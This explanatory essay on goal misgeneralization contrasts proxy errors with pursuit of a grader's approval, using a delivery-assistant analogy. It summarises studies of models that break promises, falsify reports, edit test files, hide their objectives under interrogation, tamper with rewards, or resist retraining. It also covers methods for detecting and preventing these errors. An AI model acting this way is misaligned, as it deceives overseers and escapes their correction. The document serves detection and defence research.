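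Better knowledge improves the pursuit of a proxy as well as the pursuit of a wrong referent, since an assistant with better maps finds shorter routes. The two cases differ in how the extra skill affects the assistant's marks. An assistant gets more good marks as it learns more about the dispatcher's judgement. Learning more short cuts may also bring more good marks at first, but it brings fewer once the shortest routes run through pedestrian streets.

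Learning more can also make it less clear what a pointer refers to. In *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes imagines a system whose goal is to do what a certain person wants. At first it models that person as a single rational agent, and the goal is clear. Then it learns that the person has contradictory wishes that change with the context, and the goal no longer has an obvious referent. Byrnes warns that such a crisis could come after the system has been scrupulously helpful for seven years.

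*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* is more optimistic, expecting the concepts of grader, user and developer to become sharper as models grow more capable. Both expectations could be correct, since a system might get better at identifying its user while finding it harder to determine what that user wants. This could favour the wrong referent, because "what earned a good mark" always has a definite answer, while "what the user wants" often does not.

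The errors also appear in different situations. A proxy error shows up when the task changes, such as when there are new roads or a new kind of parcel. A referent error shows up when the grading goes wrong, for instance because the dispatcher lacks information or the assistant gains access to the marks. A firm that moves its assistant to a new town with an equally well-informed dispatcher should worry about proxy errors, but the move gives it little new reason to worry about referent errors.

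### Borderline cases

Some goals look like referent errors by one standard and proxy errors by another. The table assumes that the dispatcher keeps marking plans after training.

| What the assistant pursues | Link in the reward process? | Case that separates it from punctual parcels | Mark in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early departure | No | Parcels arrive on a night train, and the dispatcher knows | Bad |
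| The wishes of whoever sits in the dispatcher's chair | No | A visitor sits there and asks for a scenic route | Bad |
| The dispatcher's approval | Yes | A bridge is closed, and the dispatcher does not know | Good |

Early departure never diverged from punctuality in training, so based on the training record alone, it would belong in the same class as approval. The table separates them partly by what the dispatcher knows, which may seem illegitimate. If the dispatcher had not heard about the night train, the early plan would have received a good mark too, and training would not have corrected the proxy.

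But a better-informed grader exposes the proxy error and hides the referent error. Once the dispatcher knows about the train, the assistant that pursues early departure loses marks, and training can change its goal. The assistant that pursues approval plans a detour once the dispatcher knows about the bridge, so it behaves perfectly while its goal stays the same.

The assistant's error with the chair is a proxy error, like that of the agent that followed its partner around the coloured spheres. It looks like a referent error because the chair is a pointer, fixed by a superficial cue, that an assistant could follow flawlessly. Byrnes gives a human example of attaching a reaction to the wrong thing. If Tessa punches someone who mistakes her for her identical twin Jessa, the victim will later be nervous around Jessa. The victim fears a definite person and may recognise her every time. But Jessa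 had no part in the punch, so a few harmless meetings with her would probably weaken the fear. The visitor in the chair has no part in the marks either, and the scenic route earns a bad mark.

The grader's approval is the most awkward case, because some researchers who study it call it a proxy. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a post from OpenAI and Apollo Research, groups it with the CoinRun agent's habit of running right and a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray. In all three cases, the system's behaviour looks correct in training while it tracks something undesirable.

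This is accurate as a description of training. However, the same post warns that reward-seeking may be hard to train away, because a reward-seeking model and an aligned one can look identical while a grader is watching. According to the accompanying paper, the standard remedy for a proxy is to add training situations where it diverges from the true objective, but this may fail against reward-seeking. The remedy should work on the X-ray classifier, which would lose accuracy on scans from hospitals that all had the same share of pneumonia patients. The researchers use "proxy" for both errors but expect them to respond differently to training.

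A model might also seek approval only as a means, for example to avoid modification. Its learned goal is then something else, which needs its own classification. Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking covers both this model and one that values approval for its own sake.

### Whether the errors correct themselves

Byrnes expects goal misgeneralization to correct itself in most cases if the system keeps learning while in use. His 2025 post *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* describes the mechanism in agents that judge plans by a learned estimate of their value. Training shapes the estimate to approximate the reward, but the two come apart in new situations. The agent then carries out a plan that it has overrated, and the disappointing reward adjusts the estimate for next time. In a simple version of this update,

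V_new = V_old + a × (r − V_old),

where V is the estimated value of a type of plan, r is the reward it actually earned, and a is the learning rate.

Suppose the delivery assistant values early plans at 1 when the night train starts running, and a is 0.1. Each early plan now scores 0, so each failure reduces the estimate by a tenth. After seven failures the estimate is 0.9 to the power of 7, or about 0.48, which is lower than the 0.5 the assistant assigns to a later departure. By then, the firm has had seven days of late parcels.

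The assistant that values approval learns nothing from the closed bridge. It expected a reward of 1 and received 1, so the term in brackets is zero. Further training does correct such a system in a different sense, by making it better at seeking reward. A reward-seeking model can be wrong about whether a grader is present or what the grader rewards, and *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* notes that continued training typically reduces such mistakes.

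Penalties for bad behaviour may have a similarly limited effect, because they can teach the model what a grader rewards in one setting without changing the model's goals. The paper cites preliminary support from 2025, when researchers found that the more a model noticed its graders while it was being trained, the less well the alignment training carried over to new situations.

Self-correction can turn a proxy error into a referent error. Suppose an assistant that likes short routes finds the table of marks and enters a 1 for a bad plan. It receives the reward, and the update makes it more likely to alter the table again. In *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes presents this as a dilemma. If an agent's estimates become perfectly accurate, it will see that tampering with its reward yields a very high reward, and it will tamper. If its estimates remain imperfect, its values differ from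 its reward, which Byrnes calls inner misalignment. Byrnes concludes that designers should sometimes prevent an update even though it would make the agent's estimates more accurate.

One response is to limit how far rewards can change a system's desires after some point. Byrnes considers this in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* and thinks it can help stop systems from exploiting a flawed reward, but it makes the final goal depend more on the path of training. For the delivery firm, fewer updates would make the assistant less likely to drift toward pursuing marks, but would also preserve any proxies it had already learned.

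Some mistakes happen only once. Byrnes's examples are an agent that copies itself out of its developers' control and one that edits its own reward function. By the time the reward could change the agent's estimates, it is too late. The dispatcher can't undo a late delivery either, but can still mark the next plan. The mistakes Byrnes describes are worse because they prevent later correction.

An agent can also escape correction by avoiding a situation. Many people refuse an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, even though taking it would be rewarding, so they never have the experience that would change their values. Some people who are already addicted take medication to make the substance less rewarding. These choices are sensible for them, but to a reward designer, they are acting on their learned values against the reward. An AI system could likewise protect an early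 proxy from later training.

Either error could therefore become permanent, but the motives for interfering differ. For an assistant that pursues the recorded mark, editing the table achieves its goal. An assistant that pursues short routes would interfere with the marks only as a means to that goal, for example to prevent retraining.

### Many drives and no single target

So far, we have assumed that a trained system has one main target. Turner argues that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain kinds of situation, and so builds up many separate routines rather than giving the system a goal to maximise.

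Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. While the robot works, its network is probably processing trash and cans, so training strengthens routines for spotting trash, approaching it and throwing it away. When the robot later learns what the button does, none of these routines gives it a reason to press the button. Pressing it might even make the robot care less about trash, so a robot that cares about trash has a reason not to press it. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, Turner adds that complete alignment with one kind of goal seems "anti-natural" and that nobody has observed it.

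If this is right, a system devoted entirely to its reward is unlikely, and so is one devoted entirely to any other single target. Turner allows that intelligent agents may have weaker, secondary values concerning reward, and that broad training may strengthen thoughts about reward because they help with many tasks. A note added in 2023 limits the essay to one family of training methods, in which the system learns which actions to take without planning through an explicit model of the world. Turner also had not analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model, which is how developers now train their most capable systems.

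Evidence from such models supports part of Turner's view. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. Højmark and colleagues show a version of o3 making that choice. A user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data described a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. The researchers picked this example for its clarity. On their tests for reward-seeking, two versions of the model took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent of transcripts. That is too often for the motive to be negligible, but it doesn't suggest that the models had a single target. The accompanying paper treats reward-seeking as a property of a model on a given kind of task. The same model may follow rules of thumb about pleasing users in ordinary chat and reason about graders when it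 writes code.

*Towards deconfusing wireheading and reward maximization* goes further than Turner and argues that a trained system that is part of the world it acts in cannot care about reward as such, although it can still wirehead. Referent errors remain possible on this view because their targets are things in the world, such as a person's belief, a button or a stored number.

If Turner is right about drives, the distinction applies to each drive instead of to the system as a whole. The delivery assistant might be drawn to short routes, avoid schools at closing time, and do whatever the dispatcher seems to like when a plan is unusual. For each drive, one can still ask what it responds to, whether that thing helps produce the reward, and what happens to the reward when that thing and punctuality diverge. The attraction to short routes would be a proxy error and the urge to please the dispatcher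 a referent error, and removing one would leave the other in place.

Several drives can also together produce a failure that can't be traced to any one of them. Suppose the assistant subtracts one point from a plan's score for each extra kilometre and five points for passing a school at closing time. In town, the detour around a school is never longer than 3 kilometres, so the assistant always takes it. The firm then expands into the countryside, where the detour is 8 kilometres. The assistant now sends the van past the school, where it waits in traffic for 20 minutes, although the detour would have taken 8 minutes at 60 kilometres an hour. Neither drive has changed, but the balance between them worked only for distances in town. This is closest to a proxy error, because a few rural tasks in training would have exposed it, as long as the dispatcher knew about the traffic.

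## How to find out which error a system has made

A delivery assistant that has proposed punctual plans for a year might be pursuing punctuality, the dispatcher's approval or early departure, and its record would look the same in each case. Neither its answers to questions about its goal nor the reasoning it writes before answering would reliably show which one it pursues. As *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* points out, a model can act on its beliefs about a grader without stating them, and its written reasoning often fails to match what it then does. Researchers therefore look for evidence that does not depend on the model's own account, by changing what the system believes, changing the tasks it faces, or examining the activity inside its network.

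### Changing what the system believes

If the assistant's goal refers to the dispatcher, its plans should change when its beliefs about the dispatcher change. The simplest way to change those beliefs would be to write in the prompt that the dispatcher now likes plans that start in the northern suburbs. But a capable model may disbelieve the statement or take it for a test. In one transcript from the paper, a model appeared loyal to users when it chose their preference over the grader's, but it was seeking approval, having reasoned that graders would reward that choice.

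The experimenters instead used *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which means training the model further on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks written as if a false claim were true. Each set of claims had about 4,600 documents, totaling about 10 million tokens (words or parts of words). The documents describe what somebody prefers or rewards but never show an AI system acting on this information, because the model might then simply imitate what it had read.

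The claims concerned harmless Python programming habits. A programmer can build a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with a longer loop, put text in single or double quotes, and write code that recovers from errors or stops at the first one. None of these choices is the correct one, so there is little reason for a model to switch on its own.

At first the team planted one preference at a time, and the results did not show whom a model was trying to please. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read documents about a fictional European law requiring comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model that learns that graders reward comprehensions might infer that users like them too, and write them for the users' sake.

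The solution was to set two parties against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader G prefers a feature f and that another party D prefers its opposite, ¬f. A second copy learns the reverse. Højmark and colleagues define the result as

grader gap = rate_f(G_f, D_¬f) − rate_f(G_¬f, D_f),

where rate_f is the share of outputs with the feature f. If the model always follows the grader, the first copy produces f and the second ¬f, so the gap is 1. If it always follows D, the gap is −1. A model that ignores both parties, or simply likes f, behaves the same way in both copies and has a gap of 0.

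D was one of three parties: the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership, or European Union law. The law, an invented "Digital Code Clarity Act", served as a control. It had no natural place in a model's situation, so a model that followed it as readily as it followed the grader would probably be following whatever it had read most recently. The team also gave the grader and D equal amounts of text.

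### The grader's growing influence on o3

The researchers applied the method to four saved versions, or checkpoints, of o3 from the training run without safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three features, six pairs of parties and two directions. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly than early ones, whichever party opposed it. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set users against leadership, or either of them against the law. If later checkpoints had only become better at absorbing documents, the gap should have grown for every pair. The shift toward the grader was clear on short Python problems but smaller and less certain on a standard set of programming exercises.

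A further experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could not complete its coding task without it. One copy of the model had read that the grader rewards completing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had read the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise. The last column gives the difference between the rates after converting each rate R to its log-odds, ln(R / (1 − R)). The paper uses this scale to compare coding features because a rate near 0 or 100 percent has little room to move.

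| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise close to 87 percent of the time before it read any of the documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. The large change was in the other copy, which became honest once it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents said the leadership wanted the task done. Anyone who tested only that copy would have seen it keep its promise 91 percent of the time. The results were similar in a second task, where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator.

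### Models with a known disposition

To check that the gap measures what it should, the team trained three variants of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, each to please one party. On short Python problems, each variant favoured the party it was trained to please. For the variant trained to please the grader, the gap against users was 81 points on the choice between comprehensions and loops.

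The variant meant to please users did less well on three other sets of tasks, where it leaned slightly toward the grader on average. The researchers attribute this to the variant rather than the measurement, because the original model already favoured the grader and the extra training moved it toward users without fully overcoming this. That is plausible, but it suggests that changes in the gap are more trustworthy than the sign of a single gap. One party's documents might also be more convincing than the other's. This could distort any one gap, but it could not explain why the gap grows between checkpoints given the same documents.

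As an independent check, Redwood Research supplied two models that had learned to pass coding tasks by editing the files that tested their work. The average gap in the grader's favour on comprehensions was 86 points for the model based on gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. For the one based on Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, compared with 2. Redwood already had the impression that the gpt-oss-120b model had absorbed its training more deeply. None of the documents mentioned editing test files, so the larger gaps suggest that these models had learned a broader tendency to satisfy graders as well as the specific habit of editing tests.

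### What the grader gap leaves open

The method suits referent errors because it reveals whose preferences a system's behaviour depends on. If the delivery firm used it to set the dispatcher's preferences against the owners', an assistant that pursues approval would follow the dispatcher, and one that pursues the owners' wishes would follow the owners. An assistant with short routes or punctuality built in would show no gap. A gap of zero therefore does not rule out an error, and shows only that neither party has more influence than the other.

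The comparison also covers only the parties that the tester names. The researchers say that OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published account of how its models should behave, might influence a model more than the grader does, but they did not test it. They also treat the grader as a single party, whereas a referent error could attach to the dispatcher's belief, the button press or the stored number. Telling these three apart would require documents that describe cases where they don't match.

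The gap also cannot distinguish an assistant that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval only to avoid being retrained. If the second assistant learned that the marks no longer affected its training, it would lose its reason to side with the dispatcher, so documents containing that claim might distinguish the two.

A small gap is especially hard to interpret because it may mean either that a model does not seek reward or that the documents never properly changed its beliefs. The team had to revise its recipe many times, and models sometimes recalled a planted claim when asked about it directly but not while programming. Finding no increase in reward-seeking in Olmo 3 is therefore weak evidence that there was none. More capable models might also notice that someone has planted a belief in them and hide what they would otherwise have done.

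### Changing one feature at a time

An assistant can pursue early departure without holding any particular belief about anyone. To detect this goal, a tester has to change one feature of the tasks, keep everything else fixed, and see whether the assistant's choice changes.

Suppose two plans are equally punctual and differ only in when the vans leave. If the assistant picks the earlier plan in ten tasks out of ten, chance is an unlikely explanation, since an indifferent assistant would do that in only one of every 1,024 runs of ten tasks. A weaker tendency takes more tasks to detect. If the assistant picks the earlier plan 60 percent of the time, a tester needs about 100 tasks to distinguish that from 50 percent, because the standard error is then 5 percentage points, half the difference.

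But a preference between equally good plans is harmless, so the tester also needs a case that separates this preference from a goal. One example is an evening when vans that leave early would miss the parcels on the night train. An assistant that prefers early departure only when the plans are otherwise equal will hold the vans for the train, while one that has early departure as its goal will not.

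Changing one feature at a time matters because results can be misleading when several features change together. For example, maze agents that chose a yellow gem over a red line misleadingly seemed to value colour above shape.

The weakness of this approach is that someone has to guess which feature to change. Nobody at the delivery firm would test departure times unless they already suspected them. Listing more features helps only partly, because some failures appear only when features are combined. Twenty features that can each be present or absent require 20 single changes but form more than a million combinations. The assistant that drove past a rural school at closing time had passed every test with schools in town, and a test with long rural roads but no school would not have revealed the failure either.

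A tester can check for a referent error by changing what the dispatcher knows. The table compares four assistants on the test with contrasting documents and on two changes to the task. In the last column, both available plans have the same departure time.

| What the assistant pursues | Documents set the dispatcher against the owners | Early vans would miss the night train's parcels, and the dispatcher knows | A bridge is closed, and the assistant believes the dispatcher does not know |
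|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels arriving on time | No gap | Waits for the train | Takes the detour |
| What the owners want | Sides with the owners | Waits for the train | Takes the detour |
| The dispatcher's approval | Sides with the dispatcher | Waits for the train | Sends the vans to the bridge |
| Early departure | No gap | Leaves early | No preference |

The night train exposes only the proxy error. The closed bridge can expose the referent error, but only if the assistant believes that whoever marks the plan doesn't know about the closure. If it suspects a test, it will expect to be judged by a tester who does know, and it will take the detour to win that tester's approval. Højmark and colleagues point out more generally that a reward-seeking model may score highly on alignment tests because it seeks high scores. Sending the vans to the bridge is therefore strong evidence of an error,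 but taking the detour is only weak evidence that there is none.

### Many habits with one cause

Testing one feature at a time can also produce a long list of faults without showing what connects them. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers created a language model that posed this problem and had four teams of people investigate it. The model had learned to exploit biases in *reward models*, which score answers during training in place of human judges, and to conceal that it did so. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt it from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, so that others could test detection methods.

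They trained the model in three stages:

1. The model read invented documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have. For example, reward models were said to like answers that recommend films, urge people to vote, or state a country's population in brackets.
2. The researchers sampled several answers to each prompt and trained the model to prefer the answers that exploited the most biases to those that exploited the fewest. They left five of the biases out of this stage entirely.
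3. Another AI model, Claude, interrogated the model about its objective, and the researchers trained it to prefer answers that gave nothing away. This suited the objective, because one of the biases in the documents was a strong dislike of answers that admit to flaws in training.

They then tested five of the trained biases and all five omitted ones, with 100 prompts for each. The second stage had increased the model's exploitation of both groups. The omitted biases are more informative because the model had never been rewarded for exploiting them and had only read that reward models favoured them. Its behaviour therefore depended on its beliefs about the scorer, as it would with a pointer goal. When a variant of the second stage trained the model only to imitate high-scoring answers, without comparing them to low-scoring ones, the exploitation did not extend to the omitted biases. A tester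 who checked only the trained biases might have concluded that both models had the same goal.

The objective resembles a referent error because its target is whatever scores the answers. But the researchers rewarded the biases on purpose, so the experiment cannot show how often such a goal arises by accident.

Questioning the model worked well until the third stage, after which it almost never confessed, even when the interrogator knew the secret or wrote the beginning of the model's reply. The 2025 audit had used two less direct approaches. Making the model write the user's side of a conversation revealed something about the biases in 1.2 percent of samples, and having it continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person did so in 11.4 percent. Even at the lower rate, 100 samples would contain at least one revelation about 70 percent of the time. In the replication, however, both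 approaches failed almost completely.

Sheshadri and colleagues had more success when they examined the network's internal activity. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks this activity down into many features, each of which ideally responds to one recognisable thing. From the 20 features most active at the marker that opens the model's turn, they picked one that also became active whenever the model exploited a bias, whether it was recommending a film or adding needless decimals to a number. The same feature responded to the invented documents. This suggests that one mechanism underlies habits that look unrelated in the model's behaviour, which testing the biases one by one could not show.

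Still, the researchers knew what they were looking for. In the original Llama model, the feature responds mainly to technical writing, including chemistry, and to text about machine learning. An auditor who found it without knowing the list of biases might have ignored it. The researchers did not run their own audit and are unsure whether the feature would have led a team to the objective.

### Signs of a grader in the model's activity

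Anthropic has looked for similar signs in its own models during training. Its June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 relies mainly on a *natural language autoencoder*, a tool that translates the activity at a single token into a short description in words. Because the descriptions are sometimes wrong, the researchers compared them with *probes*. To make a probe, they recorded the network's activity on a sentence saying that the assistant is writing code and on another that adds that it will be graded. They then used the difference between the two recordings as a direction to look for elsewhere.

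Researchers sampled 50 tokens from each of many coding transcripts and had a language model check the descriptions for signs that the model being studied was aware of a grader. These signs were most common in environments where an AI grader was at high risk of exploitation, but the studied model's own text almost never mentioned a grader. Usually the descriptions only noted that a grader existed, though some suggested that the model was considering how the grader would interpret its actions. Probe readings were higher on the transcripts where the descriptions mentioned a grader. Sparse autoencoders did not detect the awareness at all, perhaps because it is too complex a concept for a single feature. In the high-risk environments, awareness increased during training. These measurements come from a different version of the model from the one released.

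Descriptions in words can reveal things that nobody set out to find. A probe for boredom flagged a transcript in which the model had found the finished solution to its coding task in the project's history. In its written reasoning, the model presented using this solution as ordinary engineering. According to the descriptions, the model was also concerned that its choice might look like an attempt to match the grader. A tester who changes one feature at a time would have had to suspect this concern in advance to find it.

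But a system can be aware of a grader without having the grader's approval as a goal. An assistant that wants parcels to arrive on time also knows that the dispatcher marks its plans. To find out whether this awareness affected behaviour, Anthropic's researchers weakened a model's internal representation of grading while it worked. The model then hedged less about minor decisions, drew less attention to its own good conduct, and declared less often that it was following instructions, and its reward fell. The researchers did not measure other effects precisely, but the content of the model's solutions seemed largely unaffected, and they saw no great increase in misaligned behaviour. This is good evidence that some of the model's habits of presentation depend on the grader, but it is not evidence that the model as a whole pursues the grader's approval.

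The same researchers also edited training prompts to look more like real use, with more realistic user requests and parts of the software that surrounds the model in deployment. The three habits became rarer and reward fell, much as before, but signs of awareness decreased only modestly. Something else in the training prompts must therefore have encouraged the habits too. Without the internal measurements, the researchers might have attributed the whole change to the model no longer expecting a grade.

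Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 measures how often the model writes about a grader that its prompt does not mention. The model did so in most long agentic coding tasks at the start of reinforcement learning, and the rate changed little after that. This is compatible with the rise reported in June, which was mostly in unspoken awareness and concerned a different model.

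The September report also describes a case where the motive is hard to judge. In a simulation, an early version of the model spent many months talking with a user who had become dependent on it. It responded well, declining to make major decisions for the user and repeatedly suggesting friends, family and a therapist. In descriptions of its activity, the conversation appeared as a "reward-model scoring example". The model may have behaved well because it expected a score, or for other reasons while also expecting one. Repeating the conversation with the model's representation of grading weakened could help to distinguish these explanations.

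### What behaviour alone cannot show

If observing a model's behaviour for long enough could settle what it will do, looking inside it would be unnecessary. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much an observer can infer. They assume that an agent chooses whatever its own model of the world predicts will give the highest utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that the agent is *grounded*, meaning it correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the training environment. The observer sees the agent's circumstances, decisions and results, but not its model of the world. The observer then tries to predict what the agent will choose after an intervention fixes a variable at a certain value.

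The first theorem gives the exact condition under which the observer can rule out at least one decision. The agent's past behaviour puts a lower and an upper bound on the utility it might expect from each decision after the intervention. The observer can rule out a decision if its upper bound is below the lower bound of some alternative. If no decision meets this condition, then any given decision is the best choice under some models of the world that fit everything the observer has seen, but not under others.

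Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with an AI system that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Some new patients also take a drug that sets their blood pressure to a fixed level. In the training data, 40 of every 100 patients had that level naturally. Among these 40, treatment 1 worked for all and treatment 0 worked for half. The data do not show how the other 60 would fare if the drug changed their blood pressure. The system might expect the treatment to help all of them or none, so its possible expectations are wide:

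| Treatment | Known successes per 100 | Unknown | Possible success rate with the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 60 | 20% to 80% |
| 1 | 40 | 60 | 40% to 100% |

Treatment 1 looks better, but the ranges overlap. Its expected advantage could be as low as −40 points (40 − 80), and treatment 0's could be as low as −80 points (20 − 100). These are the paper's bounds of −0.4 and −0.8. In one world model that fits the data, the success rates with the drug are 80 percent for treatment 1 and 20 percent for treatment 0. In another, they are 40 percent for treatment 1 and 80 percent for treatment 0, so the system would choose treatment 0.

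The prediction becomes possible if the relevant situation was common in training. Suppose 90 of every 100 patients had the relevant blood pressure, and treatment 1 again worked for all of them and treatment 0 for half. The range would be 90 to 100 percent for treatment 1 and 45 to 55 percent for treatment 0, so the observer could rule out treatment 0. If the observer knows only that something about blood pressure will change, but not how, another of the paper's theorems shows that behaviour in training can never rule out any decision.

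So far the observer knows what the system is trying to maximise. A proxy error removes that knowledge. Bellot and colleagues consider a medical system that pursues its own notion of a patient's health instead of the marker that doctors measure. They assume that whenever the marker indicates health, the system's notion does too, with a probability of at least α. The lowest possible advantage of a treatment, as the system sees it, is then at least

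α × (share of patients with the given blood pressure and a good marker) − 1.

With α = 0.9, this gives bounds of 0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64 for treatment 1 and 0.9 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.82 for treatment 0. These are weaker than −0.4 and −0.8 but still informative. With α = 0, both bounds are −1, which is uninformative.

The formula can never give a positive number, so this assumption alone cannot rule out a treatment. The system might consider every patient healthy, including those with a bad marker. A stronger assumption can rule a treatment out. In the example with 90 patients in 100, suppose the system's notion agrees with the marker at least 90 percent of the time, whether the marker is good or bad. The system must then expect treatment 1 to succeed in at least 81 percent of cases (0.9 × 90). It can expect treatment 0 to succeed in at most 59.5 percent: the 45 with good markers, a tenth of the 45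 with bad ones, and the 10 unknown cases. The observer can therefore rule out treatment 0 without knowing exactly what the system pursues. An imperfect proxy can still allow useful predictions if its relation to the target is known well enough in training and the new situation was common there.

If the dispatcher judged every training task correctly, approval and punctuality never differed in training, so no cases show whether the assistant pursues approval. The range for every plan therefore runs from 0 to 100 percent, and more tasks of the same kind would not narrow it. This conclusion is similar to that of the impossibility theorems about training for honesty. The same is true of early departure. The owners do have evidence about short routes, because the shortest plan was late in 40 tasks and they can check which plan the assistant chose in each.

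## How each error can be prevented

After finding out that an assistant pursues early departure, the firm still has to retrain it, or train the next one so that it never acquires that goal. Some remedies add distinguishing cases to the training data, in which pursuing the wrong goal loses reward. Others influence which goal the assistant learns when the training data fit more than one.

### Searching for the cases where a proxy fails

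The goal of short routes can survive training because only 40 tasks in 1,000 count against it. *Minimax-regret training*, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose as a remedy, makes such tasks common by letting a second program choose what the system practises on. The program goes by regret. For a policy π in a situation θ, which the paper calls a level,

regret(π, θ) = best possible reward in θ − reward that π earns in θ.

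The second program, called the adversary, searches for the mix of levels on which the system's regret is highest. The system trains on that mix, and then the adversary searches again. The aim is a policy whose highest regret on any mix is as low as possible.

The short-route assistant's average regret is 0.04 when tasks are drawn at random. The average would rise to 1 if an adversary chose the tasks, because the adversary would choose only from the 40 where the shortest plan is late.

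Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this protection is general. If the system can see which level it is in, some policy does as well as possible in every level and so has no regret. If training brings a system within ε of this ideal, its regret is at most ε on every mix of levels, including the mix it meets in use. Nobody has to know the proxy in advance, whereas a tester who changes one feature at a time has to guess which feature matters.

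The adversary searches for high regret because a search for low reward would keep returning to days when a blizzard makes every plan late. Every goal scores 0 on those days, so the assistant would learn nothing from them. Regret is also 0, so the adversary does not select them.

### How rare the cases can be

The experiments used three kinds of maze. In the first, a mouse earns 1 point for reaching cheese that is usually in the top-left corner, so it may learn to go to the corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish, so the mouse may learn to go to the dish. The third is a version of the keys-and-chests game. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, then tested the agents only on distinguishing levels.

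When levels were drawn at random, as in ordinary training, agents in the corner and keys-and-chests mazes pursued the proxy unless at least about 10 percent of the levels distinguished it from the intended goal. In the dish maze, 1 percent was enough to prevent this. Below these thresholds, the agents still collected plenty of proxy reward, so they had not simply failed to learn.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared this with two kinds of adversary. One stores the highest-regret levels it has found and replays them. The other, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to stored levels, which fills its store with similar ones. Both have to estimate regret, and the practical way is to treat the agent's best score so far on a level as the best possible score. For comparison, the researchers tried an estimator that solves each maze exactly, which nobody could do for most real tasks.

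In the corner maze, every version with an adversary worked when 1 percent of levels were distinguishing, and some worked with fewer. ACCEL with exact solutions worked in all three mazes at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels, down to 1 in 100,000. The simpler adversary with the practical estimate was the least reliable.

Two of the failures show that the method depends on a good estimate of the best possible score and on having distinguishing levels to store. In keys and chests, ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than random levels. Distinguishing levels there have few chests, so an agent seldom gets a high score by luck, and the estimate of the best possible score comes out too low. The estimated regret is then low in exactly the levels that matter. The other failure occurs when training contains no distinguishing levels, so the adversary has none to store. ACCEL could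 overcome this if its random changes could turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. For the delivery firm, adding a parcel that arrives by train at nine would be such a change, but someone has to include late parcels among the things the program may alter.

For referent errors, the method can reinforce the error. Suppose the marks follow the dispatcher's mistakes. In the closed-bridge task, the assistant that pursues the dispatcher's belief earns the maximum of 1, so it has no regret and the adversary passes over the task. The assistant that pursues punctual parcels earns 0 and has a regret of 1, so the adversary would keep giving it closed-bridge tasks until it learned to send vans to closed bridges. A better search would teach the wrong referent more thoroughly. All three mazes had correct rewards, so the experiments do not show how strong this effect would be. Adding many new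 kinds of task to the search could also encourage reward-seeking, if variety favours it, as predicted.

### Asking a person which goal was meant

A single answer from a person can sometimes resolve an ambiguity that remains after training on 100,000 levels. Armstrong and colleagues tried this in CoinRun with a proprietary method called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). Their agent first trained as usual, with the coin always at the far right. It then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without receiving any reward, and recorded the first 50 time steps of each. ACE compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produced two hypotheses about what the reward had been for. One corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.

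A person can then look at one high-scoring image for each hypothesis and pick the right one, which gives the agent one bit of information. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps with the chosen hypothesis in place of a reward. The researchers also trained a "prudent" agent that maximised the average of the two hypotheses without asking anyone.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
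| Only moves or jumps right | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Two hypotheses, averaged | 65.42% |
| Two hypotheses, a person chooses | 71.70% |

The agent that received the answer turned back for coins that the standard agent ran past. It still missed more than a quarter of them. ACE is also proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check how it generates such convenient hypotheses.

The idea is older than its use in reinforcement learning. Armstrong and colleagues describe DivDis, a method by Lee, Yao and Finn that trains one network with several outputs, or heads. All the heads must fit the labelled training data. On a second, unlabelled dataset, training penalises the heads if one's answers reveal much about another's. In the maze where every door is red, adding unlabelled images of blue doors might lead one head to learn "door" and another "red". Someone then chooses which head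 to use.

In later work on value generalisation, Armstrong looks for ways to make the question unnecessary. In a small game, people walk in from the left and the player saves them by drilling through obstacles. A yellow score bar grows with each rescue. A program trained to infer the reward from human play learned mostly to recognise the growing bar. When a player blows people up instead, a large yellow frowning face covers the bar. The program scored this face as an enormous success, so an agent trained on the learned reward blew everyone up.

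The agent could detect that something was wrong, because the events it now scored highly looked nothing like the rewarded events in its training data. It added the new events to the data as unrewarded examples and relearned the reward. The resulting policy drilled constantly, which is close to the best possible play.

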